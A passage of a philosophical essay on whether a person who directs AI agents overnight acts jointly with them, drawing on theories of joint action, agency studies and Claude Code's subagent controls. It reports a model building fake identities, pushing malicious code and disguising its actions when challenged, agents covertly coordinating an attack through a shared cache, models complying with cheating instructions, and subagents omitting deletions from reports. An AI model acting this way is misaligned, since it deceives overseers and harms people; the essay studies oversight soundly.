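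But a person can intend an end without having chosen it. In Roth's birthday example, one friend picks the restaurant and the other intends to eat there with him without having weighed the options. Strasser and Wilby could answer that the second friend can still reconsider. Current language models decline some goals people give them and propose others, which at least looks like evaluating an end. Developers trained them to do this, though people also learn from others which goals are worth pursuing.

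Dana's orchestrator is a better candidate for sharing her goal than the subagents are, because she described the whole job to it. A subagent may know only that it has to copy one table. Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent its task directly, so their experiment doesn't show how much of a human's goal is preserved when one AI agent divides it into tasks for others. To find out, a researcher could give an orchestrator a goal and the purpose behind it, and arrange for one of the resulting tasks to defeat that purpose if a subagent carried it out literally. If the subagent stopped to ask, that would suggest it knew the purpose of the work. If it went ahead, the subagent might be at fault, or the orchestrator might have failed to pass the purpose on.

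### Following orders and adjusting to others

Shapiro, Roth and Story all expect a follower to incorporate an order into its own plans or intentions, not just comply with it. Suppose Dana tells the orchestrator to leave the table of unpaid orders until last. Moving that table to the end of its list is enough to obey her. If the orchestrator also postpones a check that depends on the table and tells the subagent waiting for the result that it will be late, it is fitting the rest of its plan to her order.

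The shared-store experiment provides slight evidence of this. Without the clause about checking the workspace again, about three quarters of GPT-6 Astra's agents never saved their half, even though the clause wasn't about saving values. Perhaps planning to look again gave the agents a reason to leave something there, which would be an example of a subplan affecting the rest of a plan. But the clause may only have drawn their attention to the store. GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, saved its values about as often without the clause as with it.

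Even extensive replanning doesn't prove that an agent intends to defer, since scheduling software can rearrange a whole week after one change. A functionalist like Köhler would ask whether the orchestrator has a state that plays the role of such an intention across many situations. A critic who thinks intention requires consciousness would not accept any amount of replanning as evidence.

Bratman also requires participants to respond to one another as they act. Shapiro does not require this when someone is in charge, and Salomone-Sehr could accept agents that never respond to each other.

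The agents in the experiment responded to a value in a store without regard to who had put it there. They also sometimes interfered with each other. In the run with the two digit sums, the other two agents both saved an answer under the name "eighth_term", and one overwrote the other's. The first agent read the new value, noticed that it was wrong for its own task and submitted the correct answer anyway. In some of the second researcher's runs with GPT-5 nano, there were 76 cases in which an agent read a value that another had written. In 61 of these, the agent was returning to a name it had used itself, and another agent had replaced the value. Counting all such reads as cooperation would therefore include these accidents.

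Agents that know about their partners don't always adjust well either. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Tessera and colleagues tested 13 models in long open-world games and found that models good at a task alone weren't necessarily good at coordinating. Abrahamsson and colleagues also cite a study by Hayler and colleagues, which found that leading AI agents coordinated well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models. Copies may do well partly because they tend to make the same choices, which doesn't require responding to each other. Having Dana's orchestrator use subagents from several companies would be a harder test of whether they can adjust.

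### Persisting, and knowing when to stop

An intention is supposed to survive obstacles. GPT-6 Astra's agents showed some persistence when they had private stores, where the value they needed could never arrive. They kept going back to look, so they used the store 6.2 times each on average, compared with 5.0 times when it was shared. Their instructions had told them to keep working through obstacles, but such instructions do not always help. In earlier runs that the researchers left out of their main results, they gave Gemini 3.7 Flash several versions of these instructions, up to an order not to give up "under any circumstances", and it coordinated in none of 900 runs.

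An AI subagent can persist in a task without persisting in a shared intention. Fourie describes a security test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model pursued its goal by researching the people who maintained a piece of software, creating fake identities and trying to get a maintainer to approve malicious code. When someone challenged it, the model altered its earlier activity to look harmless. It persisted, but it seems to have had no commitment to reaching its goal in a way the other people involved could accept. By Bratman's standards, it acted more like Priya secretly swapping the wine for the water than like a cook working out a disagreement.

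For Bratman, each party's intention should also last only as long as the other's does. We could test an agent for this by giving it reason to think Dana's intention had changed. Suppose that during the night the orchestrator found a message showing that the owner had sold the shop and the buyer wanted to keep the old database. If its intention depended on Dana's, it would have reason to stop and ask her before continuing. If it finished the job without asking, it would have shown persistence in working on the records, but not in working with her. Stopping when she pressed a button would be weaker evidence of a shared intention, because a simple machine with no intentions can do that.

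In Gilbert's theory, neither party may leave a joint activity without the other's agreement. If an orchestrator asked Dana to release it from an impossible task, the request would fit that theory. But a developer could produce the same behaviour with a single rule, so the request would not show that the orchestrator had made a commitment.

### What the agents know and what they owe

Bratman and Shapiro both require common knowledge, which the shared-store experiment was designed to exclude. Its agents did not even know that the others were there, unlike Ludwig's four neighbours singing the anthem at their windows. Salomone-Sehr accepts that a dancer who believes she is dancing alone can be acting together with others, so he could still count the agents as acting together if a common plan explained what they did. But it is doubtful that there was such a plan, because the researchers made the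 tasks depend on each other without telling any agent to exchange results.

Dana and the orchestrator can both see the messages she sends it, and the orchestrator could tell every subagent who else is working and what each has to do. If a subagent then avoided repeating information that it had reason to think the others already had, it would be acting on what they know. However, Dana may not know how many subagents there are, and they may not know that she exists. There could then be common knowledge between her and the orchestrator, and between the orchestrator and each subagent, but not between her and any subagent. On Bratman's account, this would be a problem for the claim that all eight shared an intention.

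AI agents can discover one another without anyone telling them. Abrahamsson and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident involving agents that OpenAI was evaluating in environments it meant to keep separate. The agents noticed signs of each other in a shared cache of software packages and turned part of it into a message board. According to an investigation by the evaluation group METR, about 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Posting on a message board makes little sense unless you expect someone to read it, so this is much better evidence of communication than the arithmetic experiment. It also suggests that agents can organise themselves around a plan that no human gave them. If so, the person who started them would be neither a participant nor the planner.

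Obligation matters mainly in Gilbert's account. Bratman, Shapiro and Salomone-Sehr all allow for joint activities in which nobody owes anyone anything. An agent could behave as if it had obligations by warning Dana before it missed a deadline, apologising afterwards, or complaining that she had not closed the website. But a system can produce an apology without having owed anything, and Köhler argues that only morally responsible agents can have such obligations. Strasser and Wilby agree that it makes little sense to blame a computer for breaking down during an important task.

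Strasser's condition that only one party needs a sense of commitment doesn't solve this problem for Gilbert. On Gilbert's theory, each party can rebuke the other for giving up, so the orchestrator would need standing to rebuke Dana. Dana might expect the orchestrator to finish, and even feel let down if it did not, but that wouldn't give it this standing. Whether it has the standing depends on what a machine can owe people and what they can owe it, which experiments on how well agents coordinate could not settle.

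## Whether directing without executing counts as doing

Dana's contribution raises a separate problem, because she carried out none of the work. The participant view and the instrument view disagree about the agents, but both require that Dana moved the records, either with the agents or by means of them. If only giving directions does not count as doing, both views fail, and Dana at most planned and started something that others did.

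In everyday speech, whether directing counts as doing depends on the verb. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, observes that you can't butter your bread by having someone else butter it. But you can move house without lifting a box, and a duke can build a palace without touching a stone. "Moving the records" sounds more like building than buttering, but to be sure we need to know why giving orders can count as building.

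### Anscombe's director

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, describes a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders. He can't see the site and gets no reports from it. He knows only through imagination what stage the building has reached and what must come next, and she admits that his imagination would have to be superhuman. She says he has practical knowledge of what is done.

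This is the knowledge Zhang and Varshney appealed to, which people have of their own intentional actions without observing them. Someone watching a woman fill a kettle knows what she is doing because he sees it happen, but her own knowledge helps to bring it about. As Hubbs (2016) explains in *Anscombe on Intentions and Commands*, Anscombe takes from Aquinas the idea that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands". The director knows what the house is like because his orders make it that way.

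Anscombe's director neither sees the house nor works on it with his hands. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, argues that she sets up the case this way to show that what makes him an agent is settling, at each step, what to do next. Someone who talked about the roof, then the doors, then the foundations might say many true things about houses without building one. The director's orders, by contrast, suit this house at this stage, so if the workmen obey them, the house gets built. Özaltun concludes that the director is the agent of the building, and that the workmen who carry the doors and pillars are not.

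The example gives a good reason to think that someone can do a thing without executing any of it. The conclusion about the workmen is harder to accept, because a bricklayer who knows what the walls are for could reasonably say that he is building a house too, even if the director is also an agent of the building. If Özaltun is right, one person can be the sole agent of work that many people carry out, which is the instrument view of Dana. But the example fits the participant view at least as well if the bricklayer is right.

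Anscombe uses a simpler case to answer the objection that the director knows only what the house would be like if the workmen had obeyed him. In it, she writes "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. If someone asks what she is writing, she can just say it, without adding "if my intention is getting executed". If the chalk fails and no words appear, what she said was false, but the mistake was in her performance, not in her judgment of any evidence.

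Philosophers disagree about what a writer knows when her chalk fails to leave a mark. Some think she still knows something, such as what she intended or was trying to do. Özaltun replies that a person cannot know what she has written if she has written nothing, and that a director whose orders are not carried out is not the agent of what happens.

An order can also fail because the person who receives it refuses. Hubbs discusses Anscombe's story of an army doctor who orders a soldier to clench his teeth. The soldier takes out his false teeth, hands them to the doctor and tells him to clench them. Hubbs distinguishes refusing an order from trying to carry it out and failing. Someone who accepts an order forms an intention to do what it specifies, so failing to carry it out is like failing to carry out an intention of his own. Someone who refuses never forms that intention. The director therefore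 depends on the workmen's willingness as well as their skill. Dana's case would resemble the broken chalk if one of her subagents accepted a task and made a copying error, but it would be closer to the soldier's if the orchestrator declined to move the unpaid orders.

### When others choose the details

Anscombe says that her director "must settle everything in a right order", but Dana settled only a goal and a deadline. If Özaltun is right that the agent is whoever gives the work its step-by-step structure, the orchestrator fits that description better than Dana does.

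But nobody who directs others decides every detail. The director presumably lets the bricklayer decide how to hold a trowel, and Özaltun allows that there may be several ways to proceed at each step. So Dana's agency may depend on which details she left open.

In another of Anscombe's examples, a man moves his arm and by doing so pumps water, poisons the inhabitants of a house, overthrows a regime and brings peace. In *AI, proofing, and the meaning of what we do*, Herzog (2025) applies the example to AI in the workplace and asks which parts of such an action we could hand to others, who might not know the other descriptions of what they are doing.

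In Dana's case, copying tables was a way of moving the records, which was a way of getting the shop onto its new database. At midnight she could say "I'm moving the shop's records" without looking at a screen, but she would have had to read a log or a message to say "I'm copying the invoices", because she never decided when that would happen. If the orchestrator never reported its choices, she would not learn of them at all. So she may have moved the records intentionally without intentionally copying any particular table. Similarly, if she had asked the agents to clear out old records, she might have cleared them out intentionally without intentionally losing any that the shop needed.

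Even her knowledge that she was moving the records is less secure than the director's knowledge of his house. His orders are enough to produce the house if the workmen follow them, but Dana's one line was enough only if the orchestrator also made many good choices. Her confidence that it would do so probably came from how well the system had worked before. This makes "the records will be in the new database by morning" partly a forecast that an observer could make. Perhaps Dana moved the records only in the sense that a passenger flies to Boston, where the passenger intends to get there and does, but someone else flies the plane.

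### Acting through someone with a role

Ludwig describes another way of doing something without executing it. In proxy agency, one party's act counts as another's because the second party has authorised it. If I give someone power of attorney and he signs the papers for my house, I have sold it. The other people involved must also accept the arrangement. A spokesperson's words commit a company only if her audience recognises that she is speaking for it.

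The proxy holds what Ludwig calls a status role. Like a twenty-dollar bill, a proxy has her function only because people collectively accept that she does. But she also has to accept the role and use her own agency to carry it out.

A proxy can have a lot of freedom. Ludwig says that if he authorises someone to invest his money as she thinks best, he is intentionally handling his investments through her, though he does not intentionally buy the particular shares she chooses. Anscombe's descriptions suggested something similar about Dana and the tables. A proxy can also have the power to appoint further proxies, as an orchestrator might appoint subagents.

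But proxy agency does not explain how Dana could move the records. It works for acts such as announcing, buying and promising, which depend on what people accept. Whether a table is in the new database doesn't depend on anyone's acceptance. The theory would be more useful if the orchestrator emailed customers in the shop's name or rented extra storage. Even then, not every description of what a proxy does also applies to those it acts for. Police officers make arrests as the citizens' proxies, but we don't say that the citizens arrest anyone.

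Garcia-Godinez (2026), in *Proxy Responsibility*, treats the authorisation and its execution as two parts of a single collective action in which both parties intentionally take part. If the orchestrator could be a proxy, Dana would take part in renting the storage just by authorising it. This would support the participant view for some of what the agents do, but it would not support the instrument view, because Garcia-Godinez insists that proxies are autonomous agents and not instruments.

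The account also limits what Dana could do through a proxy. A proxy's act counts as the principal's own only if it falls within the authority the principal gave. In Yao's example of the agent that agreed to pay for a sponsorship in Davos, the agreement would count as the man's only if he had given the agent authority to spend money on one. Garcia-Godinez also denies that ordinary employees are proxies, since they have contracted to provide services and the employer only bears the consequences of what they do. Ludwig is more willing to count people as proxies when they act for an organisation in their official roles. Most of the work on Dana's night was a service to the shop and did not involve representing the shop to anyone, so on Garcia-Godinez's account authorisation would not make that work her own.

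An AI agent probably could not be a proxy in either philosopher's sense. Garcia-Godinez says that a dog cannot be its owner's proxy because the owner cannot authorise it to do anything. Ludwig distinguishes a proxy's role from that of a prisoner of war, which captors assign without needing the prisoner to accept it. The orchestrator can write "I accept", but developers trained it to do what users ask. Whether its reply counts as accepting a role depends on whether it can adopt an intention, which defenders and critics of the participant view dispute.

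Engineers can supply other parts of the arrangement. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending existing login and access protocols to agents acting for a user, and turning permissions written in ordinary language into precise, auditable rules. A storage company could then check whether Dana had authorised the orchestrator and what she had allowed it to do. This would set the limits of the agent's authority and help others recognise it, but it would not show that the agent had accepted a role.

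Dana might not need a proxy to act in the shop's name. Ludwig gives a royal seal as an example of an object with a status function. A seal cannot accept anything, but a monarch can use it to issue a binding order. Similarly, if suppliers treated the orchestrator's messages as binding on the shop, Dana could use the orchestrator to rent storage, as the instrument view implies. The comparison is weaker when the orchestrator chooses what to promise, since a seal does not write the order. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that treating chatbots as proxies cannot settle who is responsible for the commitments their statements and promises create.

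### What people feel when they give orders

Psychologists have studied how much people feel they are doing something when someone or something else carries out their orders. The sense of agency is the experience of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world. Researchers measure it explicitly by asking people afterwards how much they caused an outcome. They measure it implicitly through intentional binding, an effect in which a voluntary act and its result seem closer together in time than they were. For example, someone who presses a key and hears a tone half a second later might judge the gap to be shorter. When a movement is involuntary, the gap tends to seem longer.

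*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (Didion, Garaialde and Coyle, 2026) describes earlier experiments with human partners. Pfister and colleagues had a leader press a button that produced an outcome. A follower then pressed a second button as quickly as possible, which produced another outcome. Leaders showed binding for the follower's action, but neither leaders nor followers showed it for the final outcome. Caspar and colleagues found that people had a greater sense of agency over an outcome when they acted themselves than when they ordered someone else to act.

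Obhi and Hall studied pairs in which one person acted to start a tone and the other responded as quickly as possible. Both showed binding, although only the initiator explicitly claimed to have caused the tone. Obhi and Hall suggested that the pair had formed a "we" identity. When a computer replaced one partner, Obhi and Hall did not find the same binding, but participants still said they had caused the tone when the researchers told them they had.

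Didion and colleagues then tested people who gave a computer an instruction. In their first experiment, 36 online participants each pressed either the space bar, which let the computer choose a direction at random, or an arrow key to specify one. A beep followed, then a synthetic voice named the direction, and a square on the screen moved that way. Over 120 trials, participants estimated the time between two of these events. They underestimated the time between their key press and the beep and overestimated the time between the voice and the movement. Their estimates for the time between the beep and the voice fell between these two. Specifying a direction made no difference to these estimates.

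The square's movement didn't matter to anyone, so the second experiment, with 50 people, used a game in which a ghost moved left or right to win or lose ten points. The researchers also removed the beep, so the voice responded directly to the key press. They kept the data from 47 people and found binding between the key press and the voice, but none between the voice and the ghost's movement. When the researchers asked people how far they had caused the movement, those who had chosen the direction mostly said they had caused it, whereas those who had pressed the space bar mostly said they had not, even when the ghost won them points.

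The statistics are stronger evidence of a difference between the two gaps than of people having no feeling of agency over the ghost. People tend to underestimate longer gaps more, so the researchers predicted each error from the length of the gap and analysed what was left over. Because of how these leftovers are calculated, they average about zero across a whole experiment. A score below zero therefore means that people judged a gap shorter than the overall pattern predicted, but not necessarily shorter than it really was. Didion and colleagues say that the raw errors showed a similar pattern. But they had no condition in which people moved the ghost directly, so their experiments can't show how much of the feeling of agency people lose by instructing a computer instead of acting themselves.

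We also can't infer much about a night's work from binding, because it concerns gaps of less than a second. The explicit ratings are more relevant to Dana. If they carry over, she would be more likely to say she caused something if she specified it than if the orchestrator chose it. Didion and colleagues warn that their simple task may not predict how people respond when more is at stake. Their computer also either repeated a choice or made one at random. An orchestrator instead chooses means that serve the user's goal, so its choices might feel more like the user's own.

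*Empirical Foundations for Meaningful Human Control*, a master's thesis by Tiebosch (2024), reviews studies in which people's sense of agency depended on whether the outcome matched their intentions. Assistance that took away some direct control could make people feel more in control if it improved their performance. Didion and colleagues cite other work in which a high level of assistance reduced the sense of agency even when it helped people reach their goals. If Tiebosch is right, Dana might feel that she had moved the records when all went well, but not on the night of the deletion, even if she had typed the same instruction both times.

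### Cheating through a machine

People may also behave differently when a machine carries out the act. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a game in which people privately saw ten die rolls and reported them for money. They earned one cent for reporting a one, two cents for a two and so on, so they could gain by lying. In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

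| How people reported | What they did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Themselves | Stated the number for each roll | About 95% |
| By rules | Told the machine which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| By examples | Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the machine | About 50% |
| By a goal | Set a dial between maximising accuracy and maximising profit | About 15% |

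A second study gave 801 people the same task but let those in the machine groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, whichever kind of instruction they had to use, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern.

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's reluctance to see themselves as dishonest. Writing "report a six when the die shows a two" spells out the lie, while turning a dial towards profit can leave the method to the machine. The results fit this explanation, but the interfaces also differed in other ways. For instance, the dial offered profit as a setting. Changing its labels to say how far the machine should prioritise profit did not remove the effect.

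The group that wrote rules is the closest to Anscombe's director, since they decided in advance what the machine would report for every possible roll. Even so, about a quarter of them cheated, compared with about 5% of those who reported for themselves, which the researchers had not expected. Some people seem to find it easier to have a machine lie for them than to lie themselves, even when they have chosen exactly what it will report.

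Dana wrote her instruction in ordinary language, as 390 people did in a third study. They classified about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, close to the level in the group that wrote rules. There was no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more often than they asked other people. So the large fall in honesty seems to come from certain ways of instructing a machine, not simply from instructing a machine.

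Compliance depended much more on who received the instruction. When told to cheat fully, many human agents reported honestly, even though they would have earned money by complying. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Newer models may respond differently. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instruction reduced compliance more than the other warnings tested.

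In Hubbs's terms, the human agents often refused to form the intention that the order called for. When an agent almost never refuses, less can stop the order from being carried out, so it would be odd for someone who asked such an agent to cheat to say that the cheating was not her doing. The same applies to the people who set the dial to maximum profit. They could earn more only if the machine misreported the rolls, so they had good reason to know what they were asking for, even though they never said it explicitly.

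### Whether feeling like an agent makes someone a participant

A sense of agency can be mistaken. Didion and colleagues describe an experiment by Wegner and colleagues in which participants wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while an experimenter stood behind them and reached through the sleeves. Participants reported some control over the experimenter's arms even though they weren't moving them, especially when they heard instructions that previewed each movement. Dana could similarly read a stream of updates that matched her expectations and feel that she was directing work she was only watching.

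People can also take part without feeling that they do. *Group Agents and the Phenomenology of Joint Action* describes Kira, a composite of several real people, who works in a university's diversity office. She believes in the office's goals, but spends her days answering emails and reading reports, and the university's statements seem remote from what she cares about. Her work is part of what the university does, yet it doesn't feel like her own. The essay's explanation is that members of large institutions often can't see the institution's goals clearly or revise them. It contrasts this with small-scale joint action, which tends to make people feel more capable. Dana set her own goal and could change it, so she lacks Kira's reasons for feeling detached, but she might still feel detached because she did none of the work.

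None of the main theories of joint action requires such feelings. Dana's feelings might be some evidence of what she intended, but not of whether the orchestrator intended anything. Feelings could still matter in practice, because a supervisor who doesn't feel that an outcome is hers may be less careful about what she asks for. Didion and colleagues suggest adding friction to such systems, so that people stop to consider their responsibility when they give an instruction.

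The ratings in the ghost game also can't distinguish the participant view from the instrument view. Players judged whether they had caused the ghost to move, and a player could say yes while thinking of the computer either as a partner or as a complicated key. A better test of how supervisors see their role would let them choose between "I did it", "we did it" and "it did it", and would vary how much of the plan they wrote, whether the agents could refuse and whether the supervisors had a step of their own to perform.

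## How multi-agent systems divide work, and how much of it a supervisor can control

All three views of Dana's role assume that her direction reaches the agents. On the participant view she has to respond to their work, on the instrument view she has to control them, and on the outside-planner view her plan has to explain what they do. How far her direction reaches depends largely on how engineers built the system.

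Suppose Dana uses Claude Code, a programming tool. Its developer, Anthropic, documents in detail how it handles subagents. The orchestrator is Claude, Anthropic's language model, and Claude Code is the program that connects the model to files, commands and other agents. As of November 2026, her instruction would travel roughly as follows.

### From the instruction to the briefs

Dana types her goal and chooses a permission mode. In manual mode, Claude Code asks her before the agents do anything that needs permission. In auto mode, a separate classifier reviews their actions. Another mode skips nearly all the prompts. Subagents inherit her choice, and their own settings can override it unless she picked auto mode or the mode that skips prompts.

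This choice matters most for overnight work. In manual mode, a subagent that needs permission at one in the morning has to wait until Dana wakes up. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* therefore advises people to approve the necessary tools before a long run. To sleep through the job, Dana has to make most of her permission decisions in advance.

She can also add her own rules. One of Anthropic's examples is a script that checks each command a subagent is about to run and blocks any that contains a word such as DELETE, DROP or UPDATE. A version that blocked only deletions might have saved the shop's records. But it would miss a deletion inside a saved program if the command that started the program didn't contain the blocked word.

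Claude then decides whether to use subagents and how many. Unless Dana has asked for a plan first, she may not learn how Claude divided the work until the subagents appear in a panel on her screen. She can ask for a particular subagent by name, but her message still goes to Claude, which writes the subagent's task.

Dana's meaning is most likely to get lost in the brief that Claude writes. Each subagent normally starts with a fresh context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the brief is the only content the orchestrator passes to the subagent. The subagent also receives standing instructions and a set of tools, but it doesn't see Dana's conversation with Claude or the files Claude has read.

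Suppose Dana had told Claude earlier that the 2019 orders look old but the accountant still needs them. A subagent assigned to clear out old records would know this only if Claude had included it in the brief. Dana could find the omission by reading the subagent's transcript, but she would have to do so before the subagent deleted the orders.

There are two ways around this. Dana can write the rule in a project file that most subagents load when they start, though the two built-in types for exploring and planning don't. Claude or Dana can also start a "fork", a subagent that inherits the whole conversation.

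This affects how we should judge the subagents. Roth's driver could question a wrong turn because his guide had told him where they were going. A subagent that deletes the 2019 orders may be unable to take an instruction's purpose into account, or it may never have been told the purpose.

### While the subagents work

By default, the subagents run in the background, several at a time, each using its own tools. Dana can open any subagent's transcript, send it a message or stop it. When one needs permission, the request appears in her main session with the subagent's name. She can refuse that one action and let the subagent carry on.

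A permission request is narrower than a question because it covers only whether a command may run, not what Dana wants. Claude Code also doesn't give most subagents the tool Claude uses to ask the user questions, so a subagent that was unsure about the 2019 orders couldn't use it to ask her. It could stop early and put the question in its report, but Claude would then have to pass it on.

Dana's answers can also have wider effects than she expects. If a background subagent asks for permission and she grants it for the rest of the session, the grant applies to every agent in the session, including Claude itself, even though she might think she is deciding about only one table.

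Claude can correct a subagent halfway through its task, but it cannot give permission on Dana's behalf. No message from an agent counts as her approval or can change a subagent's permission settings. As the orchestrator, Claude shares Dana's authority to direct the work, but permission still depends on Dana and the rules in force.

### What comes back, and when the work stops

When a subagent finishes, only its final message goes back to Claude. The commands it ran and their results stay in its own transcript. Claude may then summarise that message in its reply to Dana. For example, a subagent might report that it removed 4,000 outdated orders and copied the rest, and Claude might accurately tell Dana that the orders table had moved successfully, leaving her unaware of the deletion.

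Dana can ask Claude to repeat the reports word for word, or read the transcripts, which Claude Code keeps for 30 days by default, but nothing prompts her to do either. The panel drops a subagent as soon as it finishes successfully, so by morning it would not show which ones had run.

Claude Code scans each subagent's report before Claude reads it, because the subagent may have read a web page or file containing text written to look like an instruction. The scan marks text that imitates the program's own messages or mentions permission settings. It looks for suspicious patterns, so it would not detect that a subagent had deleted something and left that out of its report.

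Claude also combines the reports and decides when the job is finished. Dana can limit how many steps a subagent takes, and developers who build on the same software can cap what a job spends, but there is no spending cap by default. Reaching the step limit doesn't necessarily end the work, because Claude can resume the subagent. If Dana stops a subagent herself, a message from Claude isn't enough to restart it. Stopping a subagent doesn't restore anything it has deleted.

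Dana therefore controls most directly what the agents may do and whether they continue. She influences what they try to do mainly through Claude's briefs, which makes it harder to claim that the six subagents followed *her* plan. This is less of a problem for the instrument view, since Köhler's dog handler doesn't choose how the dog gets to the sofa either, though he can usually see what the dog is doing.

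### Teams, scripts and further layers of subagents

Other designs distribute control differently. Anthropic compares its own by asking who holds the plan:

| | Subagents | Agent team | Scripted workflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what runs next | Claude, turn by turn | The lead agent, turn by turn | The script |
| Where intermediate results are kept | Claude's context window | A shared task list | The script's variables |
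| Usual scale | A few tasks per turn | A handful of long-running agents | Dozens to hundreds of agents |
| Effect of an interruption | Restarts the turn | Teammates keep running | The run can resume in the same session |

In an agent team, a still-experimental feature, several copies of Claude Code work as separate sessions. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* explains that one copy leads, but teammates also message each other and pick up unassigned tasks from the shared list, so the lead does not make every decision. Dana can write to any teammate without going through the lead.

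A team looks more like the joint activities Bratman describes, because the agents can adjust to one another as they work and Dana can join in wherever she likes. But if she tells one teammate to leave the 2019 orders alone, the others may not receive the instruction, because each agent has its own context window and someone has to pass it on.

The names of the steps can be misleading too. If the lead is in planning mode when Claude creates a teammate, the teammate must send the lead its plan for approval before changing anything. Claude Code approves the plan as soon as it arrives, without the lead reviewing it, so anyone who read only that the lead had approved each plan would think the lead had checked it. The teammate's later actions still go through the usual permission prompts.

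A teammate can also refuse the lead's request to shut down and explain why. This is a little like Gilbert's walkers, neither of whom can leave without the other's agreement. But Dana can stop a teammate without its agreement by pressing a key.

In a scripted workflow, Claude writes a program that starts the agents, passes results between them and decides when to repeat a step. Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026) dates the feature's release to late May 2026. Before the run, Claude Code can show Dana the planned phases and let her read the script, approve it or cancel. In manual mode it asks for her approval every time, except for saved workflows she has told it not to ask about. In auto mode it asks only the first time, or never if she has turned on a setting that makes Claude plan workflows by itself.

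Here Dana can inspect the whole plan before it runs, which she can't do when Claude decides turn by turn. If she approves the script and goes to bed, she is like a theatre manager who reads the choreographer's notes and lets the performance go ahead. Her approval starts the plan but is not one of its steps, so by the test for outside planners it would not make her a participant in the activity.

The software also treats Claude's words differently from Dana's. In auto mode, when the classifier reviews what an agent in a workflow is doing, it does not count the task the script gave the agent as a request from the user. This is a sensible precaution, since Dana may never have seen the task. It also shows that the engineers did not assume that everything done in pursuit of her goal was done at her request.

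A script can also lose information. Anthropic's sample script starts one agent for each file in a program to look for security problems, then collects the results. If an agent fails, its result is empty, and the last line of the script removes empty results. Dana could use a script like this to check each table after the move. If a checker crashed, its table would be missing from the results, with no note that it had gone unchecked, though she could still see the failure in the progress view. Anthropic's built-in research workflow handles this better because it marks claims as unverified when its agents could not check them.

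Subagents can also create subagents. Claude Code allows three layers below the main conversation and 20 subagents running at once by default, with no limit on how many Claude can start during a session. OpenClaw, an agent framework that people run on their own machines, allows five layers by default, with up to five active subagents under each agent and eight running in total. OpenClaw doesn't give subagents messaging tools by default, but a user can list the subagents and read their logs.

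Each layer adds another brief on the way down and another summary on the way up. An agent in the third layer works from a task that other agents have rewritten three times, and its report goes through three more agents before it reaches Dana. If each rewrite kept 90 per cent of the important details, about 73 per cent would reach that agent. This figure is only an illustration, because some details are easier to keep than others. The agents would probably keep a deadline but might drop a passing remark about the accountant.

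Some work may not pass through the orchestrator. In Claude Code, a subagent with the messaging tool can restart one that has already finished. In an interactive session, the restarted agent reports to the subagent that contacted it, not to the main conversation. This strengthens the case that the agents were working with each other, but makes it harder to say that Dana was working with all of them.

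### How many agents one person can serve

Even if Dana could see and address every agent, she would run out of time. Researchers who study people controlling several robots use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can handle. They estimate it from neglect time, which is how long a robot can work usefully without attention, and interaction time, which is how long the person must then spend on it before it can work alone again.

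fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

With 20 minutes of neglect time and 4 minutes of interaction time, Dana can supervise six agents. After she has dealt with one agent, it works alone for 20 minutes. In that time she can spend 4 minutes on each of five others before the first needs her again. The "+ 1" in the formula counts that first agent.

This assumes that the agents need Dana at evenly spaced intervals. If all six stopped at once, the last would wait 20 minutes for its turn. If the working periods and conversations instead varied at random around the same averages, following the exponential distribution used in simple queueing models, each agent would wait nearly six minutes on average for Dana. About four of the six would be working at any moment, compared with five if the stops were evenly spaced.

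Switching between agents also takes time, because Dana has to remember what each one was doing. If that takes two minutes, the interaction time rises from four minutes to six. The formula then gives about 4.3, so she can serve only four agents.

With an orchestrator, Dana talks to one agent, which talks to the others for her. If an orchestrator also needed four minutes of attention after every 20 minutes of work, she could handle six orchestrators. With 20 subagents under each, she would have 120 subagents working for her, but her fan-out would still be 6, because it would measure how many conversations she could keep going. It would not measure how much she knew about what the 120 subagents were doing.

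The number of subagents matters again when they need Dana's permission. If each of six subagents asked once every 20 minutes, Dana would get a request about every three minutes. With 120 subagents, she would get one every ten seconds. An orchestrator can direct the subagents for her, but she still has to approve what they do unless someone or something else can.

Reviewing every action is even harder. If six subagents each take 40 actions an hour, Dana has 240 actions to review, which leaves 15 seconds for each if she never takes a break. With 20 subagents she would have 4.5 seconds, and with 100, which a scripted workflow can reach, less than one second. In 15 seconds she could probably see that a command deleted something, but she could not find out whether the accountant needed it.

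Giving a supervisor more time to review each action would not solve the whole problem, because two actions that are harmless separately can do damage together. One subagent might mark the 2019 orders as archived, and another might delete everything marked as archived. A supervisor who reviewed each action separately could find both reasonable.

Laurynas Adomaitis, a researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, describes a colleague who can have seven agent terminals open at once. He says this works, but someone working this way can't really see what the agents are doing or how a decision in one terminal affects work in another. A supervisor would have about eight and a half minutes an hour for each of the seven agents, which may be enough time to assign tasks but far too little to follow the work.

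Adomaitis also describes an experiment in which a multi-agent system worked on a large software product for two weeks with little human involvement. When the system had to validate every intermediate result perfectly before continuing, it got stuck in loops. It made progress only after the agents were allowed to write imperfect code and fix it later. This is one informal account, but it suggests that checking every step can hold up the work even when no human does the checking. Fixing mistakes later is usually possible with code, but it may not be in Dana's job, where a deleted order might be impossible to recover.

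He compares this kind of oversight to the work of an experienced project manager, who can't know everything but can often sense when something is off. That seems a fair description of skilled supervision, but the manager's sense comes from years of seeing how projects go wrong, and Dana may be relying on summaries written by the system she is trying to judge.

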